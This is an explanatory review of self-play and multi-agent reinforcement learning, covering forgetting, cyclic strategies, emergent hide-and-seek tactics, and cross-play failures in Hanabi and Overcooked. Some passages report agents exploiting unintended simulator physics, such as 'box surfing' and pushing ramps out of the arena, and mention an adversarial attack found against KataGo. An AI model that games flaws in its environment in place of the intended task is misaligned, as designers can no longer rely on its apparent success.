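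There are signs of the same forgetting in a much larger game, the strategy game StarCraft II, where DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. They found that plain self-play produced agents that were highly rated but more forgetful, as measured by their lowest win rate against their own past versions.

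### Flaws that a copy never attacks

Even in games with no hidden information, such as chess and Go, players who keep switching to a best response may never settle on a strategy. In an example from Schmid, the first player moves left or right and the second player replies. If the first player always goes left, any policy with the correct reply to left is a best response, even if it blunders after a move to the right. The first player then switches to the right to exploit the blunder. The second player corrects that reply but is now free to blunder after a move to the left, and the cycle can repeat forever. Schmid shows that, in games with no hidden information, the process is sure to reach optimal play if each best response is also correct in positions the current opponent never leads to.

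In that example, the first player at least finds each blunder. In self-play, the same network usually controls both sides, so it may overlook a flaw both when defending and when attacking. Suppose a Go network wrongly evaluates a surrounded group of stones as safe. The copy playing the other colour makes the same mistake, so it doesn't attack the group. The flaw loses no games, so training doesn't correct it. Search offers limited protection because it relies on the same network.

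Training partly corrects a flaw that comes up occasionally, but only in proportion to how often the flaw matters. If a type of position arose once in a million games, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would have contained about five examples.

The training of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program descended from AlphaZero, fits this explanation. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, after outside researchers found a particular attack, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began in December 2022 to start about 0.1% of its self-play games from positions in which that attack is under way. *Updates and a New Run*, from the trading firm Jane Street, describes a similar approach to a single hard Go problem. The KataGo team took starting positions from the problem but did not give the program the moves that human experts considered best. The team had been unsure whether a bot could learn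 the problem well, because the problem involved large-scale fights and unusual shapes, two known weaknesses of Go programs.

Too little experience may not be the only cause, since a network can encounter a kind of position often and still not learn to play it. Strong programs also make mistakes in ordinary-looking positions. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the Go program on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. Stronger networks chose better moves, but KataGo still had difficulty competing with the solver.

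Missing opponents can also mislead people who compare agents. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not yet appeared.

### Tactics that are worse until practised

Self-play can miss some strategies because the agent abandons them before it learns to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft agent that has learned to build ground units and use them well in battle. If it builds air units instead, it uses them badly and wins less often. To benefit from air units, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce such a sequence.

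Suppose the agent wins 50% of games against a copy of itself with ground units and 10% with air units, but would win 70% with air units after enough practice. It gets better with air units only by building them, but it loses most of those games, and each loss makes it less likely to build them again. Unless it improves quickly, it stops building them while they still win only 10% of games. This is a local optimum in the strict sense. It resembles the trap of the Climb Game, except that the agent's own later actions, rather than a partner's, make the promising choice look bad.

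The AlphaStar team used human games to get past the barrier. Each agent first learned to imitate human players, and imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then penalised the agents for departing from the imitation policy and rewarded some of them for following a strategy sampled from human data. This kept human strategies in use long enough for the agents to practise them.

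The barrier also affects defence. An agent that never builds air units never faces them when it plays against a copy of itself, so it gets no practice stopping them.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game are extreme cases, and cycles may matter less in games that people play for their depth. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the policies in such a game form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width is the amount of cycling among policies of that strength. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone, but many ways to play moderately well, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The hypothesis therefore predicts that cycles shrink as play approaches the top.

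In the strict version, the policies divide into layers $L_1,\dots,L_k$. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From top to bottom, the layers grow to a maximum size and then shrink.

Real games are not this orderly, so Czarnecki and colleagues also use a looser version called Nash clustering. They compute an equilibrium mixture over all available policies, and the policies used in that mixture form the first cluster. They then remove those policies and repeat the calculation with the rest. The size of a cluster measures how much cycling occurs at that level. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any lower one, but a single policy may still lose to a policy from a lower cluster.

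Their main theorem concerns the wide part of the top. They call a game $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. They prove that, for any table of wins, draws and losses among $\lfloor 2^n\rfloor$ players in which each win for one player is a loss for the other, such a game contains policies whose results against each other match the table.

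The proof constructs policies that each have an identity number, which they encode in binary in their opening moves. Each policy reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves, looks up the prescribed result in a table, and plays to produce it, even if that result is a loss. Since the table can prescribe any results, it can describe a cycle through all $\lfloor 2^n\rfloor$ policies.

For Go, the construction divides the 19×19 board in half and lets each player use the 180 points on its own side. The order in which a player fills these points can carry

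$$\log_2(180!)\approx 1{,}090\ \text{bits},$$

and both results remain possible because a player can always resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, a number with 302 digits. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 policies. Ten minutes of a modern video game such as StarCraft allow at least 36,000 bits, if each player sends one bit with each of 60 tiny movements a second. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move decides the game.

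### Do cycles really shrink near the top?

The policies in the proof play badly. They spend much of the game exchanging numbers and then often lose deliberately, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the spinning top. They also state that the theorem does not prove the overall shape, because it guarantees long cycles somewhere in the game but sets no upper limit on cycles among strong policies. The prediction that strong policies form only short cycles, which matters most for a highly trained agent, therefore depends on experiments.

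Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying depth, including some designed to lose. The clusters were largest at medium strength in noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, among other games. Even in 3×3 Go, the strongest level contained more than one style of play. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing with strength, contrary to the prediction.

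The agents' design may account for some of the narrowing. An agent that could not search to the end of the game moved at random, so shallow searchers with different random seeds played differently. In noughts and crosses, the deepest searchers could search all nine moves and did not need random ones, so they had less room to differ. In another calculation, which covered all policies of a given search depth instead of a sample, the cycle length that the theorem guarantees fell rapidly as the depth increased. This length is only a minimum, so the actual cycles may be much longer.

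About 900 AlphaStar agents also formed a spinning-top shape. However, new agents were trained to beat earlier ones, so Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may reflect this training process more than StarCraft itself.

Human chess also provides evidence. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than one billion games from two online servers. They grouped players by Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, and calculated how each group scored against the others. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and declined above that range, as the hypothesis predicts.

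This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of games. Sanjaya and colleagues treated each rating group as a single strategy, which averaged out any cycles among different styles at the same rating. When two groups had never played each other, the researchers filled in the result predicted by the Elo ratings, and Elo predictions are always transitive. These gaps are most likely at the top and bottom of the rating scale, where there are few players, so the method may have removed some cycles there.

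The AlphaStar population included some agents trained only to beat the latest versions of its main agents. The other experiments did not search for a policy designed to beat one particular strong agent. Such a policy could be weak against everyone else, and a sample of generally competent players would then probably not include it. A weak policy that reliably beat a very strong one would contradict the strict, layered version but not the looser, clustered one. The attack on KataGo tests whether such a policy exists.

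### Convergence to the wrong equilibrium

With more than two players, self-play can reach an equilibrium strategy that still loses. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, show this with two symmetric games whose rewards always add up to zero. A reasonable minimum goal in such a game is an average reward of zero, which is an equal share.

In the first game, three players each vote for one of two options. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the one in the minority gets −1. A unanimous vote for either option is an equilibrium. The researchers fixed two opponents who each chose the first option 49% of the time and the second 51%. Against them, voting for the second option earns about 0.01 per game on average, and voting for the first loses about 0.01. Self-play settled on the first option in roughly half of the runs, while a learner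 that trained against these two opponents always found the second. The loss is small only because the opponents were almost evenly split. Against two opponents who always chose the second option, a player who always chose the first would lose 1 every game.

The second game has 30 players and three actions. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, then B is the best action, followed by A and then C. Otherwise C is the best, followed by B and then A. The 29 opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%, so B was the best choice against them. An agent that starts self-play by copying this mixture also learns that B is better than A. But its copies all move from A to B together, and once fewer than a fifth of them choose A, C becomes the best action. They all end up playing C, which is an equilibrium. Against the real opponents, who still played the original mixture, the self-play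 policy averaged −12.67 per game, compared with +1.00 for the learner that trained against them.

All the versions of self-play that Ge and colleagues tested had this result. One started from scratch, another started from a perfect copy of the opponents' policy, and a third started from the same copy but was penalized for moving away from it. The researchers designed the game and chose the opponents to produce the failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The poker program Pluribus, for example, succeeded with self-play.

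The learner that trained against the actual opponents could also be beaten easily by a policy chosen to exploit it. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games with more than two players, no fixed policy guarantees an equal share, even if the other players must all use the same policy. A player that knows this shared policy in advance can always secure an equal share by copying it, because symmetry then gives everyone an average payoff of zero.

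## How do emergent behaviours arise, and why do they look like the best available play?

A learner placing black stones on an empty Go board, with no opponent, can surround the most territory by lining the edge of the board. Once it has found this plan, it has nothing left to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with several agents learning together, where one agent's solution often creates a new problem for the others, and their solutions create new problems in return. The paper calls such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

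Competition does not guarantee a long sequence of new behaviours. *Neural MMO* (2019), which presents a simulated world for large numbers of agents, describes competition as magnifying a curriculum rather than supplying one, so the environment has to contain something for agents to discover.

The strategies in use at any moment look purposeful and complete because training has already removed most of the mistakes that current opponents would exploit. Most of the remaining flaws are ones that only a later opponent would exploit.

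### Hide-and-seek

The most detailed record of this process is *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

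Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of them the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received 1 at every step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. Nothing rewarded the agents for touching objects, yet most of what they learned involved objects:

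| New behaviour | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort | About 25 million |
| Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
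| Hiders lock every box and ramp before building the fort | Later still |

Locking the ramps seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage. It lasted for well over 200 million games, about twice as many as in all earlier training. Then the seekers began what the team called "box surfing", in which a seeker brings a box to a ramp at the far edge of the arena, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it and steers it to the fort. The early steps bring no reward without the last one, so the agents were unlikely to find the whole sequence by chance. The StarCraft agent that never learns to use air units faces a similar barrier.

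A plateau shows only that the training process has not yet found a counter. Someone who stopped the experiment at 200 million games would have had good grounds for calling the locked ramps a solution, because the behaviour made sense, had beaten every tactic the seekers had tried, and had been stable for a long time. Baker and colleagues now expect no more than six stages in this environment. They may be right, but they had earlier expected the locked ramps to be the last stage.

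The reward curve is also hard to interpret because the game is essentially zero-sum, so a flat curve can mean that both teams are improving equally or that neither is improving. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box surfing. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

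### The same game with fewer stages

How far the agents got depended on technical choices unrelated to the rules of hide-and-seek. The standard set-up updated the network on batches of 64,000 short pieces of play and reached the locked-ramp stage after 34 hours. With half the batch size the agents needed only slightly more games, but with a quarter or an eighth of it training never converged. The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, could normally see the whole world, including what the agent itself could not see. With a critic restricted to the agent's own view and the same amount of computing, the agents never got past the stage in which seekers use ramps, so someone who saw only that run would think that forts do not work.

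Less varied training games also led to fewer stages. With random walls, all six stages appeared, even with one agent per side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size went through four stages, and games with one agent per side went through only two. In most of the two-stage runs, the hider ran away and used a box as a movable shield. This may be close to the best a lone hider can do in an open arena, so these runs do not prove that training failed to find a better strategy.

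The hiders' behaviour in one variant looks more like a local optimum. Hiders could earn extra reward by eating food in a central square while hidden, and each time they ate a piece, a new one appeared elsewhere in the square. When the square's sides were one sixth or one fifth as long as the arena's, they learned to build a fort around the whole square, though the larger square took three times as much training. When the sides were one quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The experiment does not show whether the larger fort was impractical with the eight boxes available or whether half-built versions earned too little reward for training to continue in that direction.

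People can also underestimate how good the best play is. In another variant, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

### Wrestlers, penalty kickers and a fort under attack

Two years earlier, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid agents in one-on-one games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. Agents received a reward of 1,000 for winning and a penalty of 1,000 for losing. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, they also received a small reward at each step for basics such as standing and moving forward, because an agent that cannot stand never wins by accident. The agents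 developed several behaviours that no reward term specified. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Penalty kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, to mislead the defender.

When Bansal and colleagues left the early rewards on permanently, defenders learned to stay upright but not to defend, and kickers learned to carry the ball into the goal instead of kicking it. A kicker facing such a defender has little reason to learn anything better. A defender from the normal training easily stopped these kickers.

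The choice of training opponents also made a large difference. When agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues compared humanoid sumo wrestlers from four training schemes. Those trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of their matches against the others and lost 53%, while those trained against opponents from the most recent half of training won 63% and lost 17%. Other researchers later exposed weaknesses in even the better wrestlers by training opponents specifically to beat them.

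The same back-and-forth appears in team games and can emerge with little computing. Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, trained five guards and five attackers for a day or two on a laptop. The attackers win if one of them reaches a fort, and every agent can shoot. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, and the attackers responded by approaching from all sides. After the guards spread out to cover them, most of the attackers advanced on the right while one waited on the left and slipped in once the guards were busy shooting at the others. The guards then spread out more widely and stopped that too. Rewards rose and fell throughout training, and each team's peaks coincided with the other's lows.

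Deka and Sycara then trained a single guard policy against all the attacker strategies that had appeared, choosing one at random for each game. This time the guards' reward rose without swinging, but the attackers were no longer learning and so could not adapt to the guards. The result shows that one policy can handle a known set of attacks, but not whether it can handle attacks outside that set.

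The frequency of a tactic does not show that it is good either. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) compared trained agents with agents that act at random. Trained attackers used two recognisable tactics in over 98% and 94% of games, and defenders used two of their own in 92.6% and 81.4%. These figures show that training produced definite habits, but a random opponent is a low standard for judging how good those habits are.

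### Do gains against recent opponents hide losses against older ones?

Progress is hard to measure when the only available opponents come from the same training. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained a population of 32 agents to play simulated two-a-side football, with teammates and opponents drawn at random. At first all the players chased the ball, which earned a small separate reward. Later they spread out and passed. One test gave a player the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. An early version of the agent completed 0 passes when the teammate was on one side and 31 when the teammate was on the other, while a much later version completed 76 and 56. Interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

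This is a clear improvement in cooperation, but it did not produce a single best team. Liu and colleagues found three teams that formed a cycle among ten trained with different methods. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ratings put B first and A fifth and implied that B would beat A in 62% of their games, but B won only about 40%.

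Liu and colleagues therefore used Nash averaging, which finds an equilibrium mixture of the available teams and scores agents by their results against that mixture. Unlike Elo, it does not give an agent a higher score just because the tournament contains many copies of an opponent that the agent beats. The two methods also ranked the newly trained agents differently, and the one with the highest Elo rating was not the best against the three chosen teams. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) later used Nash averaging during training to decide which agents in the population to copy.

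*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), a badminton study, comes closest to testing directly for hidden losses. Ding trained agents on single rallies and rewarded them only for the result. After each shot, the agent also chose where to move next. The agents learned to hit fast, deep shots when the opponent was out of position, to hit softer, shorter ones when the opponent was already waiting at the back, and to follow a short shot towards the net. When Ding kept the shots but made the agent return towards the centre each time, it lost 79% of rallies to the unaltered version.

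Ding saved copies of an agent throughout training and played them against one another for 200 rallies per pairing. Later copies usually beat earlier ones, but not always, and Ding notes that an agent can be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because a result near 50% over 200 rallies is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and the detailed results come from one training run.

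When agents trained mainly against the latest copies of themselves, their improvement levelled off after about 3 million steps. Ding then continued training with 70% of the opponents drawn from a broader range of older copies, and the agents improved until about 5 or 6 million steps. This pattern held on average over five runs, although individual runs varied. The learning method had not changed, so at least part of the limit came from the opponents. However, the ratings also came from matches against saved copies, so training against older copies partly prepared the agents for the matches used to rate them.

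Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, made a similar check in four simulated games: sumo and fencing between four-legged robots, air hockey between robot arms, and boxing between humanoids. Many of the opponents were earlier copies of the agents. The final agents won or drew more than half their games against every earlier copy tested, but this is a weak criterion, since an agent that won 10%, drew 45% and lost 45% would meet it. The boxing result is much stronger, because the final agent won over 80% of its games against every earlier copy. In sumo, four people played five games each against the final agent and won two of the 20. These results are evidence against serious forgetting, at least in boxing, but nobody in these tests was specifically searching for a weakness.

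Training against all past opponents can also produce more general strength. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each new program had to compete with all the previous ones. The programs became generally robust, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour, whereas runs that were only adapting to their own past opponents would probably have diverged.

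### Discoveries about the game and about the simulator

Box surfing works because agents in the hide-and-seek simulator move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move the box along with itself, which a person could not do. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI, where most of them worked, wrote that it had not known the environment allowed some of the agents' strategies.

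Packt Hub lists several other odd behaviours from OpenAI's account. Hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the designers penalised leaving the arena, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

The last two of the six stages therefore exist only because of a quirk that lets agents move without a foothold. Otherwise, locking the ramps might have been the final stage, as the researchers expected. Building forts and using ramps, by contrast, depend on features the designers included on purpose. The reward doesn't depend on whether a tactic uses an intended feature or a quirk, so within the simulator box surfing is as good a tactic as any. The difference matters when someone changes the simulator or wants to use the behaviour elsewhere.

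Ding's badminton results show how to test for this. In the normal simulator, the agent with 6 million steps of training beat the one with 3 million in 86.5% of rallies. When Ding reduced air drag by 20% without retraining either agent, the figure fell to 54.0%. Most of the advantage from the second half of training had depended on how the shuttlecock flew. One likely reason is that long shots that had been landing just inside the back line now went out. The learned court movement was much less sensitive to changes in the simulator. It beat returning to the centre in 74–81% of rallies under every change Ding tried, including changes to drag, running speed and reaction time.

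### Skills that carry over to other tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether what agents learned in hide-and-seek helped them with other tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with two other groups. One group started from scratch, and the other had first trained in the same kind of world with a "curiosity" reward for reaching rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although they had built shelters in many millions of games.

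Later stages did not consistently transfer better. Agents from the final stage were 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as any. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's way of representing the world carried over, but that its skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse. The agents coped better with changes to the game itself. The hiders' reward declined only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps, more than they had trained with.

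Wrestling gave a more favourable result. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid sumo wrestler to simulated gusts of wind, which it had never encountered, and compared it with a humanoid that had learned only to walk. The wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps under the weakest gusts and 123 under the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for the walker. Competition alone had taught the wrestler a skill that worked without an opponent. However, sumo mostly requires staying upright while being pushed, which the walker had never had to practise.

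Rho and colleagues went further by separating choosing a skill from carrying it out. One part of each agent picked one of five or six skills, and another part turned the skill into movements without any information about the opponent. An extra reward encouraged the skills to differ. After training, the researchers replaced the first part with a person who chose skills by pressing buttons. Five people, two of them authors, used the sumo robot's skills to get through a maze and push a cube, and the boxing robot's skills to get through another maze. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task, even though the robots had no further training and the tasks ran in a different physics simulator. Because people did the planning, this shows that the movements transferred but doesn't show that the strategies for winning would. Rho and colleagues also point out that a game teaches only the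 skills it demands, so a boxing robot is unlikely to learn to handle objects delicately.

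## How closely is a policy fitted to the partners and opponents it trained with?

A skill that transfers to a new simulator can still depend on the other players. Agents that learn together meet only each other, so a high score may come from general ability or from habits that suit a particular partner or opponent. A simple test is to repeat the training several times and swap agents between the runs.

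### Swapping agents between training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure called joint-policy correlation. They train two agents on the same game $K$ times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then play every player-1 policy with every player-2 policy for 100 episodes and record the two players' combined reward in a $K\times K$ table. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold pairs of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the proportional loss is

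$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

One of their games was laser tag. Two agents move around a small map, each seeing mainly what is in front of it, and an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 and strangers averaged 20.03, so the loss was

$$\frac{30.44-20.03}{30.44}=34.2\%.$$

All these agents had learned the same game under the same conditions. The loss was over 60% on a larger map and 71.7% on a third map, where the agents saw less of their surroundings. The reward counts hits by either agent, so the loss means that agents from the same run hit each other more often than agents from different runs did, presumably because each had learned where to expect the other.

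Two other games showed almost no loss. When the agents collected apples and could not tag each other, the averages were 147.34 and 146.89. When both had to reach their destinations to earn a point, the averages were 108.73 and 106.32, a loss of 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games require no coordination. The agents in the second game share a reward, but each agent's best route hardly depends on what the other does. A shared reward therefore fits two policies to each other only if one agent's best action depends on the other's behaviour.

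The proposed remedy was a scalable version of policy-space response oracles, which trains each policy against a mixture of others. It reduced the losses in laser tag to between 5.5% and 15%. The loss can also be measured in games with more players, but $K$ runs of an $n$-player game give $K^n-K$ groups that mix players from different runs, and the loss can differ between players.

Researchers now usually call this kind of test cross-play. In a cooperative game, a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means the agents rely on conventions they share only with their training partners.

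### Private conventions in Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such conventions with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both get its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so another pair has probably agreed on a different one. An agent from one pair matches an agent from another with probability 1/9, for an expected score of 0.11. Agents that have not trained together would do best to choose the 0.9 lever, but training for the highest self-play score would never lead them to it.

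The nine levers are symmetric, meaning that relabelling them leaves the game unchanged. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, trains each agent with a partner whose labels it shuffles at random:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets a partner that may pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11 in training as well. Agents trained with Other-Play chose the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

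Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build one stack per colour in numerical order, for at most 25 points, and lose a life for each card played out of order. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Players can also agree on extra meanings for hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them.

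The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. One variant added an extra task, in which the agent predicted whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Each score is an average over 12 agents with different seeds and network designs:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
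| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show the differences in cross-play. In one mismatched pair from the base method, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play rules out only conventions that treat the colours differently. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", as one Other-Play agent did. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly after Other-Play, while more complex ones developed incompatible strategies. The prediction task helped more than Other-Play alone, which Hu and colleagues attribute to agents acting on what they know about the cards instead of on private signals.

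A third player makes coordination harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with bots that imitate people.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 with the self-play agent, losing all their lives in 85%. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

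The self-play agent in this test had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So an agent can do well with unfamiliar partners trained almost identically and still do badly with people. Human mistakes probably explain part of the drop in both agents' scores, but not the gap between the two agents.

### Cooking with people

Self-play has produced agents that beat people at Go and StarCraft without training against them, which is surprising if private habits are so common. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, attribute this success to the games being competitive. In their zero-sum example, an agent that plans for the worst case expects a reward of 3, and a human opponent's mistake raises it to 7. In their cooperative example, the agent aims for 8 but gets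 1 when its human partner makes a mistake. Their explanation for competitive games assumes that the agent has prepared for the worst case, which self-play does not guarantee.

To test the cooperative half, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In some kitchens the cooks constantly get in each other's way, and in one neither can serve soup alone.

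Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and trained one imitation model on each. The first model was a training partner, and the second was a simulated human for testing. Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of other agents, did very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did much worse with the simulated human, and struggled to match a model that only imitated people. An agent trained with the first imitation model did considerably better.

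The simulated human was a weaker player than a self-play agent, which explains part of the drop. Carroll and colleagues checked this by training an agent directly with the simulated human. With that partner, the new agent scored lower than a self-play pair does, but much higher than the self-play agent did. Tests with real people showed the same ordering in most kitchens, with smaller differences.

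A planning program, which had no learned policy, also did far worse with the simulated human, even though it computed near-optimal joint plans and revised them after each of its partner's actions. It planned as if its partner would move optimally. If the best plan was for the partner to fetch an onion, the program kept acting on that plan even when the partner was clearly heading for a plate.

Training with a varied population of partners does not always help. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomato soups to the game and tested an agent trained this way with a person who collected only tomatoes. The agent ignored the person's choice and mixed in onions, which made the soups worthless.

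### More randomness during training

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which may not be available in a complicated task. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a standard setting can often replace it. They increased the entropy bonus, the extra reward for acting randomly. Their example is a game in which both players receive the same reward:

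| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player 1: second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1: third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairs that agree on either the first or the second action score 2. But when players from different pairs in a large population are matched, they score 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. A player who always chooses the third action scores 1 with any partner.

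If the partner chooses the first action with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the first action is better than the third only if $p>3q$. When the partner slightly favours the first action, that action becomes better than the second, so the agent starts to favour it too and the preference can grow. A strong entropy bonus evens out the two probabilities faster than the preference grows. In tests with bonus weights from 0.4 to 1.4, agents stopped favouring one of the two symmetric actions at a weight between 1.0 and 1.2.

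Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general type has such a threshold. Above it, training from any starting point leads to the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof applies to training with exact gradients, infinitely small steps and separate parameters for every situation. An earlier version also covered noisy updates of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error.

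The resulting policy can be very random and therefore score poorly. After training, each agent switches to always taking its most probable action, which often recovers the lost score. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a common policy gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations. They compared a bonus weight of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players:

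| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. The cross-play score of 24.45 also beat the previous best, 24.30, which came from a method designed for cross-play. Someone who chose the bonus by self-play score alone would have picked the lower one in every row. In Overcooked, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to a bonus weight of 0.50, while earlier work on the game had used at most 0.1.

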